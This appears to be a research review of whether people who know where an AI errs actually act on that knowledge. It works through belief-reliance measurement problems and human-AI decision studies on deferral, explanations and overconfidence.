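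Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play 14 games with three options per player. On average, participants failed to choose the best reply to their own stated beliefs in almost half the games. Their stated beliefs also reflected deeper strategic thinking than their choices, as if they saw the game differently in the two tasks. Rey-Biel (2009), in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, found more consistency in ten such games, where 67.2% of choices were the best reply to stated beliefs.

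*Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) lists seven studies in which people did what their beliefs implied 52% to 89% of the time. These rates need to be compared with chance. The 89% comes from games with two options, where random clicking would give 50%, and the 52% from games with three, where it would give 33%. A user who disagrees with an AI also has two options, to keep her answer or to switch, so chance is again 50%. User A does what his beliefs imply in 62% of disagreements, only 12 points above chance, and user B does so in 85%.

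People often fail to act on their stated beliefs even when they don't have to remember them. In *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019) had 100 students rank the possible outcomes of each game and state their beliefs about what the other player would do, then left both on the screen while the students chose. Only 54% of choices were best replies to those beliefs when outcomes were valued in money. The figure was 57% when the researchers used the students' own rankings, which could reflect concern for the other player. Students made fewer mistakes when the mistakes cost them more money. Counting inconsistent choices therefore makes people look worse than calculating the points they lost, because a count gives near-ties the same weight as large losses.

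People may also just slip, so Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker estimated a single statistical model of choices and stated beliefs that allowed for random errors. They could still reject the idea that both came from the same expectations. A simple version of this test works for user A. Suppose his chance of switching depends on *g*, the expected gain in points from switching in a disagreement:

*chance of switching = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−λg</sup>)*

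The larger *λ* is, the fewer slips he makes. Outside sport, *g* is 0.79 − 0.21, or about 0.59, and his switching rate of 70% implies a *λ* of about 1.4. On sport, *g* is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, so with the same *λ* he would switch 36% of the time, but he switches 60% of the time. Slips of this kind could never raise his switching rate on sport above 50%, so something other than noise must be making him favour the AI there.

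The comparison with games is limited because economists usually ask what a player believes about the game in front of her, whereas an AI researcher may ask about the AI's errors on sport questions in general. Users do not always recognise a sport question. Asking about each question separately avoids this problem but may change behaviour. Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, found that asking for beliefs during a repeated game could alter how people played it, though Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found mostly insignificant effects in games played once. Researchers could check for this effect by including a group that makes the same decisions without being asked about beliefs.

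### Noise, group averages and correlations

All the scores so far are expected values. If A took many tests of 100 questions and behaved the same way each time, his score would vary with a standard deviation of about 4 points. On tests of 30 questions with the same mix of topics, the standard deviation would be about 7 points out of 100, which is as large as his gap, so a short test can't reliably measure one person's gap.

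One remedy is to ignore whether each final answer was right and credit every switch with its expected gain, 0.59 points outside sport and −0.40 on sport. This cuts the standard deviation on a 30-question test to about 3 points in 100, but it gives users no credit for telling good advice from bad within a region. Another remedy is to ask more questions. Caplin and colleagues got usable estimates for individuals with 160 photographs, which took participants about 25 minutes.

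Short tests also inflate the informed benchmark. Suppose a user and the AI are each right 70% of the time in some region, so choosing between them can't improve accuracy. A researcher who estimates both rates from five questions and takes the higher one will get 81% on average, and the user will seem to have missed a gain that wasn't available. Estimating the accuracies from different questions, or from many users, prevents this.

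Stated beliefs are noisy too. Wolff and Folli asked participants for the same probabilities twice, seven seconds apart, and often got different answers. If A's estimates of the AI's accuracy and his own each have a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, he will rate the AI above himself on sport about 8% of the time. When he does, 4 of his 7.2 lost points will be attributed to misunderstanding instead of to not acting on his beliefs. Asking several times and averaging the answers reduces these errors.

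For a group, the researcher should calculate the losses for each person and then average them. Suppose half of the users think the AI is right on 30% of sport questions, the other half think 90%, and everyone acts on their belief. The average loss is 2 points, all of it from misunderstanding. But the average belief is 60%, below the users' own accuracy of 70%, and the average switching rate on sport is 50%. Judging by these averages, the group seems to know that the AI is weak on sport but follow it half the time anyway, so the 2 points look like a failure to use that knowledge.

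Many studies report only a correlation between a test of users' knowledge and a measure of their reliance. This correlation can be low even when there is no gap between what users know and what they do. Suppose users' estimates of the AI's accuracy on sport range from 20% to 65%, and they all know that their own answers are right 70% of the time. If they all keep their own answers, they are acting on their beliefs, but the correlation is zero or undefined. A high correlation doesn't rule out a gap either. If these users instead switched to the AI's answer at half the rate of their estimate, so that those who said 50% switched in 25% of disagreements, the correlation would be perfect. Yet they would all sometimes be following advice they believed was less likely to be right than their own answers.

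Noise also weakens correlations. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no noise. If both reliabilities are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as 0.4. An analysis with several noisy measures can also attribute one measure's effect to another. Caplin and colleagues worried that self-knowledge might seem to matter only because they had measured ability imperfectly. When they corrected for measurement error, the estimated effect of self-knowledge was larger and less precise but still significant.

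How much people's choices change with their beliefs is more informative than whether the two are related. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people's reliance depended mainly on how accurate they thought the AI was. But in a model that also included their confidence in themselves, a 40-point rise in the AI's perceived accuracy only about doubled the odds of handing it a task, for example from a 50% chance to 68%. If that rise took someone's rating of the AI from 20 points below her confidence in herself to 20 points above it, acting on her beliefs would mean going from never handing over the task to always doing so. Noise in the reported beliefs probably reduces the estimated effect of beliefs, as does anything participants knew about particular questions, so the model does not give the size of the gap.

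## What studies that measured both have found

Most experiments that tried to measure both what users know about an AI and what they do with its advice measured one well and the other loosely. One experiment came close to measuring both well.

### Workers who wrote the right rules

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag had online workers answer questions about short Wikipedia passages. They removed a sentence from each passage, so some questions were hard or impossible to answer from what remained. For each question, workers could give their own answer or press a button to let an AI answer. The AI was simulated, and it was always right on some of the 11 topics and always wrong on the others.

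Fifty workers first took nine lessons, each on a different topic. In each lesson, a worker answered a question, saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, looked at two related questions and a list of typical words, and then wrote a rule about when to use the AI. The researchers used these rules to test comprehension and assessed them without looking at the workers' later scores. They judged that 25 workers had drawn the right conclusions, such as "The AI is not good at answering questions about plants." Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature of the questions, and 11 wrote something irrelevant.

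The workers then got 15 new questions, of which the AI answered seven correctly, and earned a bonus for each correct answer. They could not see the AI's answer before handing it a question, but their rules stayed on the screen. The researchers scored answers with F1, which measures how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer. A perfect match scores 100. The AI alone scored 46.7.

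| | Workers with the right rules | Other taught workers |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the whole test | 62.8 | 53.5 |
| Score on questions they answered themselves | 73.9 | 60.6 |
| Score on questions they handed to the AI | 53.4 | 50.0 |
| Share of questions handed to the AI | 53.3% | 58.9% |

Seven out of 15 is 46.7%, so the AI's wrong answers must have scored about zero. A group's score on the questions it handed over is therefore roughly the share of them that the AI got right, and this can be used to estimate which questions the workers handed over. Those with the right rules handed over about 4.3 of the 7 questions that the AI got right (61%) and 3.7 of the 8 that it got wrong (47%). If they had followed their rules on every question, the figures would have been 100% and 0%. The other workers handed over 63% and 55%, so knowing the rules made only a small difference to which questions people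 gave the AI. The workers with the right rules scored 53.4 with a margin of error of 6.7 points, so they may have chosen no better than at random.

The lessons left out two of the 11 topics, but only about one in ten test questions covered them, too few to explain the result. Some workers may have misjudged a question's topic. For example, one question asked which of two films came out first, but part of its passage was about golf. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that people can know the rules, have them in view and still apply them incorrectly.

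The number of points workers lost this way is less certain. A worker lost nothing by handing over a question they could not have answered anyway, and because no group worked without the AI, there is no measure of how often this happened. Assuming the workers with the right rules did equally well on all the questions they kept, whatever the topic, following their rules would have earned them between about 68 and 86 points instead of 62.8. The lower figure assumes they would have got all 3.7 of the wrongly handed-over questions wrong, and the higher one assumes they would have answered those questions as well as the ones they kept.

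The 9-point lead of the workers who wrote good rules is weak evidence that good rules raise scores. Most of the lead came from questions they answered themselves, and they may have been better or more careful readers. The randomised comparison showed a much smaller difference. The 50 workers who had lessons scored 58.2, while another 50 who had no lessons but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it scored 57.6.

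A third group of 50 learned from examples that the researchers chose by a different method. Only 14 wrote the right rules, and these 14 scored 44.6 on the questions they handed to the AI, slightly below the AI's score on the whole test. This figure is imprecise because it comes from so few people, but it is consistent with the earlier results.

### Accuracy notes beside each case

Mozannar and colleagues left workers to decide which rule, if any, covered a question. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, the notes appeared beside the cases they described, so participants didn't have to make that decision. Even so, compared with showing the AI's answers alone, the notes significantly improved participants' accuracy in only one of the six failure regions, the woodpeckers.

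The notes may have had more effect on ordinary cases, those outside the failure regions. The AI was almost always right on these cases, so participants' accuracy on them is a good proxy for how much they relied on it. On ordinary hotel reviews, people who saw the AI's answers were about 14 points more accurate than unaided people, and the gain was about 21 points for those who also had notes on other reviews. On ordinary satellite images, the gains were about 5 and 6 points. Participants may have taken the absence of a note as a sign that the AI was reliable on that case.

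Cabrera and colleagues describe this greater reliance outside the failure regions as the more consistent of the notes' two effects, but their statistical tests support it less than that description suggests. The significant differences on ordinary cases were between people with the AI and people without it. On the bird task, participants with notes did not differ significantly from those who saw only the AI's answers, and the researchers report no significant difference for the other tasks. The groups were small, so the tests could again have missed a real effect.

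The researchers also did not test what participants knew, but at the end they asked an open question about patterns in the AI's behaviour. More people with notes than without described its failures, though the comments were inconsistent. One person without notes wrote that the AI usually got the main class of bird right but could confuse its subclasses, which was the pattern the researchers had designed into both bird regions. This person's group still did worse on the woodpeckers than people who had no AI. The paper does not link comments to decisions, so we cannot tell whether the participants who saw the pattern were also the ones who followed the AI's wrong answers. Ratings of trust in the AI and of its helpfulness did not differ significantly between people with and without notes.

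### Knowing what an AI does well

Users can also learn a lot about an AI without learning where it fails. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (2021), Nourani, Roy and colleagues asked 110 students to check whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as a limit on how many days a week they could use pineapple. The students searched 30 cooking videos with an AI trained to recognise actions and objects. Four of the rules depended on things the AI recognised well, such as carrots, and four on things it recognised badly, such as pineapple. About half of the students saw the AI's strengths first, and the rest saw its weaknesses first.

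Afterwards, the students estimated how accurately the AI detected particular items. Those who saw its weaknesses before its strengths underestimated its accuracy on the items it recognised well, while those who saw its strengths first estimated more accurately. But the second group also made more mistakes in judging whether the staff were following the rules. The order in which students saw the strengths and weaknesses accounted for about 6% of the variation in mistakes.

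The paper describes this as a more accurate mental model together with more errors, but it isn't clear evidence of a gap between knowledge and reliance, because the two groups differed only in what they knew about the AI's strengths. Their estimates for the items it recognised badly did not differ significantly. A student who correctly learns that the AI is good at finding carrots, and then trusts it on pineapple, is not ignoring anything she knows. When the students predicted whether the AI would match 12 video stills to a search, all groups were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Explanations of the AI's decisions made students more confident in these predictions but no more accurate.

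The test may also have missed some of what students knew about the AI's weaknesses. The researchers compared students' estimates with the share of the AI's matches that were correct, which leaves out videos it should have matched but did not. A student who gave pineapple a low estimate after noticing that the AI often overlooked it could have been marked wrong. Nourani and colleagues suspect that most students did not notice such omissions, because finding them meant watching many unmatched videos.

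Reliance was also uncertain, since the researchers did not record how often students accepted the AI's results. They inferred over-reliance from the mistakes and from how much students said they had used the explanations, which only half the students saw. The number of searches per rule did not depend on the order. The experiment shows that early success with an AI can leave people less careful, but it can't show that they acted against what they knew about its errors.

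### Knowing how an AI works

Understanding how a system works may not help people catch its errors either. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools write a job application letter in a laboratory in 20 minutes. Whenever participants asked for help, an assistant running on a version of GPT-3.5 offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

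Half of the participants first watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it produced its suggestions. On a quiz of seven questions, none of them about the assistant's mistakes, the people who had seen the longer video averaged 6.08 and the others 5.17. Nearly all of the difference came from two questions about how the assistant worked internally.

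| | Video on use only | Video on use and workings |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requested suggestions accepted | 65.1% | 68.5% |
| Accepted suggestions that contained a planted mistake | 14.6% | 22.6% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 |

Only the last row differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.015), though the share of accepted suggestions with mistakes came fairly close to significance (p = 0.084). The finished letters of the people who had watched the longer video also needed more corrections, according to the writing checker Grammarly. Two researchers who rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone found no significant difference.

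Both groups were avoiding flawed suggestions. If they had chosen without regard to mistakes, about 40% of the suggestions they accepted would have been flawed. Consistent with this, most participants said in interviews that they had noticed the errors. Some avoided the flawed suggestions and others accepted and then corrected them, so accepting a flawed suggestion did not always mean overlooking the flaw.

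The difference between the groups may also have been due to chance. Only 42% of those who saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others. When the researchers adjusted for this, the difference in flawed suggestions per word was no longer significant (p = 0.073). In their pilot with eight people, the difference went the other way, with flawed suggestions making up 11% of those accepted by people who had learned how the assistant worked and 22% of those accepted by the rest. Rismani and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory, and the safest conclusion is that learning how the assistant worked did not make people better at rejecting its mistakes.

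### Predicting an AI's answers and deciding with its help

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared a comprehension test with real decisions on the same material. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI's judgments of whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanation was four photographs of meals it treated as similar for half of the meals, and a list of the ingredients it had supposedly recognised for the other half.

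In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. They saw how much fat each meal contained, so predicting the AI's answer amounted to predicting whether it would be right. In the second, other participants judged the meals themselves without knowing the fat content, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations with explanations.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
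| First experiment: predictions of the AI's answer that were correct | 64% | 64% |
| First experiment: the same, where the explanation contained a mistake | 40% | 41% |
| Second experiment: correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Second experiment: correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The two kinds of explanation were equally good when judged by the predictions. But people who saw ingredient lists followed 52% of the AI's wrong recommendations, compared with 37% for those who saw similar meals (p = 0.01). The first experiment alone would not have shown this difference. Asking people which version they trusted would have been misleading, because 65% of the participants in the second experiment said they trusted the one with ingredient lists more. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

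The experiments cannot show that anyone failed to act on what they knew, because different people took part in each. The people making decisions also earned $5 instead of $2, which may have made them more careful. The AI's mistakes followed no pattern that participants could have learned. Participants could catch a mistake only by studying the explanation and noticing, for example, that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Most people had little else to go on, since 18 participants who judged the meals without the AI were right only 46% of the time. The experiments are good evidence that a test of prediction can fail to detect differences in reliance, but they provide little evidence about the gap between one person's knowledge and reliance.

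### Expectations and bids

The diagram experiment in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* measured expectations and reliance in the same 577 people. The researchers varied how many errors participants saw the AI tool make in the ten demonstrations, and whether those errors fell on the simplest or the most complex diagrams. They had predicted that failures on simple diagrams would put people off more, because such failures are more surprising.

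Participants bid an average of 23 cents to use the tool after seeing it fail on simple diagrams and 25 cents after seeing it fail on complex ones, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.161). But their expectations, which they rated before and after the task on statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity", did differ. Relative to where they started, these ratings were slightly lower after failures on simple diagrams than after failures on complex ones (p = 0.036).

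This looks like a change in beliefs without a change in behaviour, but the evidence is thin. Both effects were in the same direction, and both tests were one-sided, meaning they checked only for a difference in the direction the researchers expected. A two-sided test for expectations would have given about p = 0.07. The ratings were also about AI in general, so someone could give the same ratings whether or not she had noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams.

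An average bid is also a poor measure of whether people used the pattern. Participants bid on eight new diagrams, of which two were easy, four medium and two hard. Someone who had learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid less on the easy ones and more on the hard ones, and someone who had learned the reverse should have done the opposite. Both could have acted perfectly on what they knew and still had the same average bid, just as user A's errors nearly cancelled out in his overall agreement rate. Comparing each person's bids on easy and hard diagrams would be a better test.

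The location of the errors did seem to matter for people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. In this group, those who saw five errors on simple diagrams bid significantly less than those who saw five on complex ones. The researchers had not predicted this and found it while exploring the data afterwards.

### Studies in which better knowledge improved decisions

In other studies, people who learned more about an AI's strengths and weaknesses used it better. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes one from the Explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The study paired people who had played the strategy game StarCraft 2 for 50 to 100 hours with an AI that had learned to play by trial and error. In the first version of the task, a player defended a base with two groups of five soldiers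 and could control both or hand one to the AI. In the final version, players still chose when to use the AI, which helped in some situations and did harm in others.

The researchers measured players' performance and their mental models of the AI when they played alone, when they played with the AI, and when they played with it after studying explanations of its behaviour. The explanations let players replay a game, see the AI's predictions of how well it would do, and select any of its actions to see what had led to it. For instance, the AI might have attacked a certain spot because of the number of enemies nearby and the health of its own soldiers.

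After the explanations, players had a better idea of when the AI would do well or badly, and they performed better with it. The researchers found no evidence that either improved significantly without explanations, which makes it less likely that players were just getting better with practice. The paper summarises lessons from the programme and leaves the full results to another publication, so it's hard to judge how large the improvements were or whether the players who learned most about the AI were the ones whose play improved most.

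The setting favoured the explanations. The first version of the task went badly because it needed an AI too complex to explain in about an hour to people with no background in the subject. The researchers then designed the final version so that the AI had clear strengths and weaknesses and the task was hard enough for help to be worth having. They say that players had a strong incentive to understand the AI. Knowing the AI's errors should therefore have changed players' decisions. Even so, Druce and colleagues found that players began with badly wrong ideas about the AI, partly from years of playing against computer opponents in commercial games.

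The experiment by Biswas and colleagues on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images gives more direct evidence that beliefs affect choices. Of everything the researchers measured, people's estimates of the AI's accuracy best predicted when they handed work to it, though the prediction was far from perfect.

### What separates the two groups of studies

The studies tested very different kinds of knowledge:

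| Study | Test of knowledge | Measure of reliance | Both measured in the same people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues (2021) | Written rules about the topics on which the AI fails | Which questions workers handed over | Yes |
| Cabrera and colleagues | None, only an open question at the end | Accuracy inside and outside failure regions | No |
| Nourani and colleagues | Estimates of the AI's accuracy on items; predictions of its output | Mistakes in the task; reported use of explanations | Yes |
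| Rismani and colleagues | Quiz on how the assistant works | Flawed suggestions accepted | Yes |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Predictions of the AI's answers | Wrong recommendations followed | No |
| *Effects of Generative AI Errors* | Ratings of AI in general | Bids to use the tool | Yes |
| Druce and colleagues | Mental models of when the AI does well or badly | Performance with the AI | Yes |
| Biswas and colleagues | Estimates of the AI's accuracy on each task | Handing tasks to the AI | Yes |

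In the two studies where decisions improved or changed with knowledge, the knowledge was about how well the AI would do on the task at hand. In most of the others, users learned something else, such as how a writing assistant produces its suggestions or that an AI is good at spotting carrots. Their decisions did not improve, but they could not have used what they learned to identify which of the AI's answers to reject. These studies suggest that a general understanding of an AI may not protect people from its errors, but they are poor evidence that people disregard what they know about those errors.

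The workers in the study by Mozannar and colleagues knew which topics the AI failed on and still handed it nearly half of the questions on those topics. They had to work out the topic of each passage, then decide whether they could do better than an AI whose answer they could not see. In contrast, people in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues could easily tell the tasks apart, because checking grammar looks nothing like planning a trip. The StarCraft players had also played alone before they worked with the AI, so they could compare its play with their own.

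The studies also made different comparisons. Druce and colleagues compared players with their own earlier performance, and Biswas and colleagues compared people with higher and lower estimates of the AI's accuracy. These comparisons can show that knowledge helps or that beliefs matter, but not how much knowledge people left unused. Mozannar's results can look good or bad depending on the comparison. Workers who wrote good rules scored 62.8, which was better than the 53.5 of those who wrote poor ones but worse than the 68 to 86 they could have scored by following their own rules.

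## Why users who know the AI's errors may not act on the knowledge

User A loses 7.2 points by not acting on beliefs that are entirely correct. The size of the loss does not show why he fails to act on them, and what would help depends on the reason. Labeling questions about sport would help if he fails to notice the topic, but not if he thinks he knows nothing about sport himself. The cause is also unclear for the workers whom Mozannar and colleagues taught in 2021, who had correct rules on the screen and still deferred to the AI on nearly half of the questions it got wrong.

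Before looking for a cause, a researcher has to check that users know about the AI's errors. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who never learned the right answers were persuaded 48% of the time by an assistant that was always wrong, and 38% of the time by one that was always right. They had little way of telling which assistant they had, so their reliance is poor evidence that they ignored something they knew.

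### Failing to recognise the case

A user may know that the AI is weak on sport but not notice that a question about a stadium's architect might count as sport. To test this, a researcher can label each question with its topic for a random half of the users and compare the two halves' switching rates on sport. The label should give only the topic. If it also gives the AI's accuracy, as the notes in the study by Cabrera and colleagues did, it reminds users of the AI's weakness, and either the topic or the reminder could cause a fall in switching. Asking users to sort the questions by topic afterwards shows whether they can recognise sport questions when they try.

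Suppose User A always keeps his own answer when he thinks a question is about sport and always switches to the AI's when he thinks it isn't. His switching rates, 60% on sport questions and 70% on the others, would then mean that he recognises only 40% of the sport questions and mistakes 30% of the others for sport. Hardly anyone is that bad at recognising sport questions. Such error rates would be more believable for a region like "questions whose answer has changed in the past year".

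It is still unclear whether people become warier when they recognise an error-prone topic. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish doubts prompted by the answer itself, such as an inconsistency in it, from doubts prompted by knowing that this kind of content is often wrong. The studies they reviewed usually covered only one kind of content, such as medical questions. Without a less error-prone topic for comparison, those studies can't show whether the topic made people more careful.

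### Not thinking of it, or saving effort

A user can recognise a sport question and know the AI's record on sport, yet not think of that record while answering. Blanchard and colleagues point out that people who are cooperating on a task seldom assess whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. A researcher can prompt users by asking, just before they decide, how likely the AI is to be right on this question. If they switch less often on sport questions than a group that was not asked, users had the knowledge but were not using it. The prompt probably needs to be specific. In one experiment in the review, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular falsehoods it had generated.

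Users who know that an AI makes errors may still accept its advice to save the effort of checking it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the work of checking an AI against what they gain from being right. Their participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In one experiment, 114 people earned 1 cent for each right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and they followed wrong advice less often when the pay was higher. In another, the AI's explanation highlighted the places where its route went through a wall, and the 15 people who saw these highlights never accepted a wrong answer.

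Fifteen is a small number, but the result suggests that people rarely follow an answer they can see is wrong. Users who know a failure region still don't know which answers in it are wrong, so they have to do some work of their own to benefit from that knowledge.

Higher pay can also fail because users do not doubt the AI's advice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, on which their AI was almost always wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one of the five experiments, which had 843 participants, some earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. The payments cut the average number of requests for the AI's advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 16%. People with the same payments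 and no AI got 27% right. In another of the experiments, most participants who could consult the AI seem to have believed its advice. They rated their confidence in their answers at about 75 out of 100, compared with 30 to 38 for those who could not consult it.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 450 participants reasoning questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI that gave right or confidently wrong answers at random. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. When these people consulted the AI, they rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% for the others, and accepted slightly more of its right ones (92% against 88%). So they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious of the AI. The AI's errors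 followed no pattern, so feedback could not have taught people where it failed, and they probably thought harder about each answer. But the researchers did not test pay and feedback separately. In an earlier experiment, they limited some people to 30 seconds per question. This made checking harder, but these people did not accept wrong answers more often (72%, against 75% without a limit).

Saving effort is a poor explanation for user A's behavior. He has already answered each question when he sees the AI's answer, so keeping his own answer takes no extra effort. A user who wanted to save effort would also follow the AI outside sport, where A rejects its advice 30% of the time. Effort matters more when users see the advice immediately and can accept it without working out an answer.

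### Being persuaded by the answer itself

A convincing answer may also outweigh a user's general doubts about the AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two trivia tournaments, where 23 experienced players worked in teams with 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams' own answers were right 43% of the time, and their final answers 82%.

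The researchers measured 57 features of the AI systems' explanations and checked how well each one alone predicted whether the answer was right and whether the team chose it. The best predictors of a right answer were a language model's ratings of how well the explanation showed understanding of the question (76% of cases predicted correctly) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%). Surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations (70%) or had similar wording (66%), predicted the teams' choices. Only one feature, whether the explanation was based on evidence from the question, was among the six best predictors of both.

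The difference is suggestive but not large. The AI systems were right about 59% of the time, so calling every answer right would have done fairly well. Surface signs can also be useful. One team abandoned an answer that an AI had endorsed with 95% confidence because the other AI, at 80%, had cited the text of the question, and the other AI was right. The researchers only observed what teams chose, so something else that accompanied the quotations may have persuaded the players.

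The same teams made reasonable use of what they knew about the AI systems when they had no answer to look at. On questions that any player could answer first, they could mute an AI in advance. They muted the systems up to 30% more often on topics where the systems did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning, and gained 79% of the points that perfect foresight about when to mute would have gained them. They tended to mute late, but a team has no knowledge to act on until it has seen an AI fail. Teams made decisions with and without an answer in view on different kinds of question, so the comparison can't show that seeing the answers made the difference.

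A researcher can test whether an AI's answer changes a user's confidence in it by asking her how likely the AI is to be right on a question, before and after showing her the answer. If her estimate rises from 50% to 80% when she reads the explanation, and she then follows the AI, she is acting on her latest belief. Hiding the explanations from half of the users would show whether the explanations caused the change. Mozannar's workers handed questions to the AI without seeing its answers, so persuasive answers can't explain their choices.

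Users should sometimes judge the answer itself, as well as considering how often the AI errs on that kind of question. In Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people who saw a language model's explanations on law school admission questions agreed with 89% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. For people who saw only the answers, the figures were 62.5% and 27.5%. On visual puzzles, people who saw a language model's explanations corrected 16% of the wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups could be due to chance. Explanations can therefore help people find individual errors on some tasks, but even the best group failed to correct more than half of them.

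### Misjudging one's own ability

If user A thinks he would get only 45% of sport questions right himself, his loss comes from misunderstanding, even though he knows the AI's accuracy. Asking users to estimate their own accuracy in each region would reveal this.

In the first experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles after learning that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. They had no such figure for their own accuracy. Alone, they got 37% right but rated their confidence in these answers at 3.7 out of 5. After seeing the AI's answers, they got 50% right. For each extra point of confidence in their own answer, the odds that they would adopt a conflicting answer from the AI were 42% lower.

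He and colleagues studied the effect of overestimating oneself. After each of two sets of six logic questions, their 249 participants guessed how many they had got right. In the first set, 101 people guessed too high:

| Guess about their own score | Switched to the AI when they disagreed | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | 32% | 45% |
| Correct | 53% | 61% |
| Too low | 50% | 72% |

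He et al. conclude that people who overestimate themselves under-rely on AI. But under-reliance could also cause the overestimation, because someone who rejects good advice scores lower, which makes it more likely that her guess was too high. Participants were also guessing the score they had reached with the AI's help, so a high guess may reflect faith in the AI as much as in themselves.

As a remedy, the researchers then gave about half of the participants a four-question tutorial between the two sets. The AI was wrong on two of the questions. Participants saw the correct answers, and an explanation whenever they had chosen wrongly. Of these participants, 87 had made a wrong first guess, and their average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. The 50 who had guessed too high then corrected more of their wrong answers when the AI was right (RAIR rose from 0.24 to 0.36) and kept more of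 their right answers when it was wrong (RSR rose from 0.29 to 0.52). However, neither change was significant at the stricter level the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses.

Among the 37 people who had guessed too low, accuracy fell from 73% to 55% after the tutorial, and RSR fell from 0.72 to 0.30. He and colleagues suggest that these people began to overrate themselves or lost faith in the AI after seeing it fail. But their switching rate hardly changed (47% before and 48% after), so they do not seem to have become warier of its advice. Part of the fall is probably luck, because people were more likely to end up in this group if their first set had gone unusually well, and that luck would not have carried over to the second. Comparing them with people who also guessed too low but had no tutorial would show how much the tutorial contributed.

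### Holding the belief weakly

Users may also repeat what they learned about the AI without being sure of it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* distinguishes how well people expect a tool to perform from how certain they are of that estimate, and calls this certainty clarity. The researchers did not find the difference in bids they had predicted, and then proposed that reliance depends on both the estimate and its clarity. They did not ask participants how certain they were, so the study did not test this idea.

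In the running example, suppose a user hears that the AI is right on 82% of all questions and 50% of sport questions, but is not sure that the sport figure applies to the questions in front of her. If she gives the sport figure a weight of *w* and the overall figure the rest, her working estimate for sport is:

*estimate = 50w + 82(1 − w)*

This is higher than her own accuracy of 70% whenever *w*, the weight she gives the lesson, is below 0.375. She could then answer "50%" on a quiz and still follow the AI on every sport question.

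A weak belief also changes quickly with experience. If a user's 50% estimate of the AI's accuracy rests on the equivalent of four sport questions, two right and two wrong, and she then sees the AI get four more right, her estimate rises to 6/8, or 75%, and she should start following it. If the estimate rests on the equivalent of 100 questions, the same experience raises it only to 54/104, or 52%.

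A researcher can measure how certain users are by asking for a range as well as an estimate of how often the AI is wrong. If weak beliefs cause the gap, users who give wide ranges should account for most of it. Showing them many more of the AI's answers to sport questions, marked right or wrong, should then narrow their ranges and make them rely less on the AI for sport. Repeating the lesson in the same words should have much less effect.

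### Accepting the errors

Some users know where the AI fails but still accept its answers there because answering themselves isn't worth the time. Suppose a user faces 20 sport questions and needs a minute to answer each one herself or ten seconds to accept the AI's answer. Answering them all herself would get her 14 right, compared with 10 if she accepted the AI's answers, but would take nearly 17 minutes longer. At 10 cents for each right answer, she would earn an extra 40 cents, or about $1.44 an hour for the extra time. The informed benchmark counts only right answers, so it records a loss of 4 points even though she made no mistake in accepting the AI's answers.

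*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of 51 daily chatbot users felt that chatbots had made them more able to shape their own lives, and gave this more weight than the chatbots' errors. The researchers, from Google and the research firm Gemic, studied these users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025, through video diaries and interviews of about two hours in their homes and offices.

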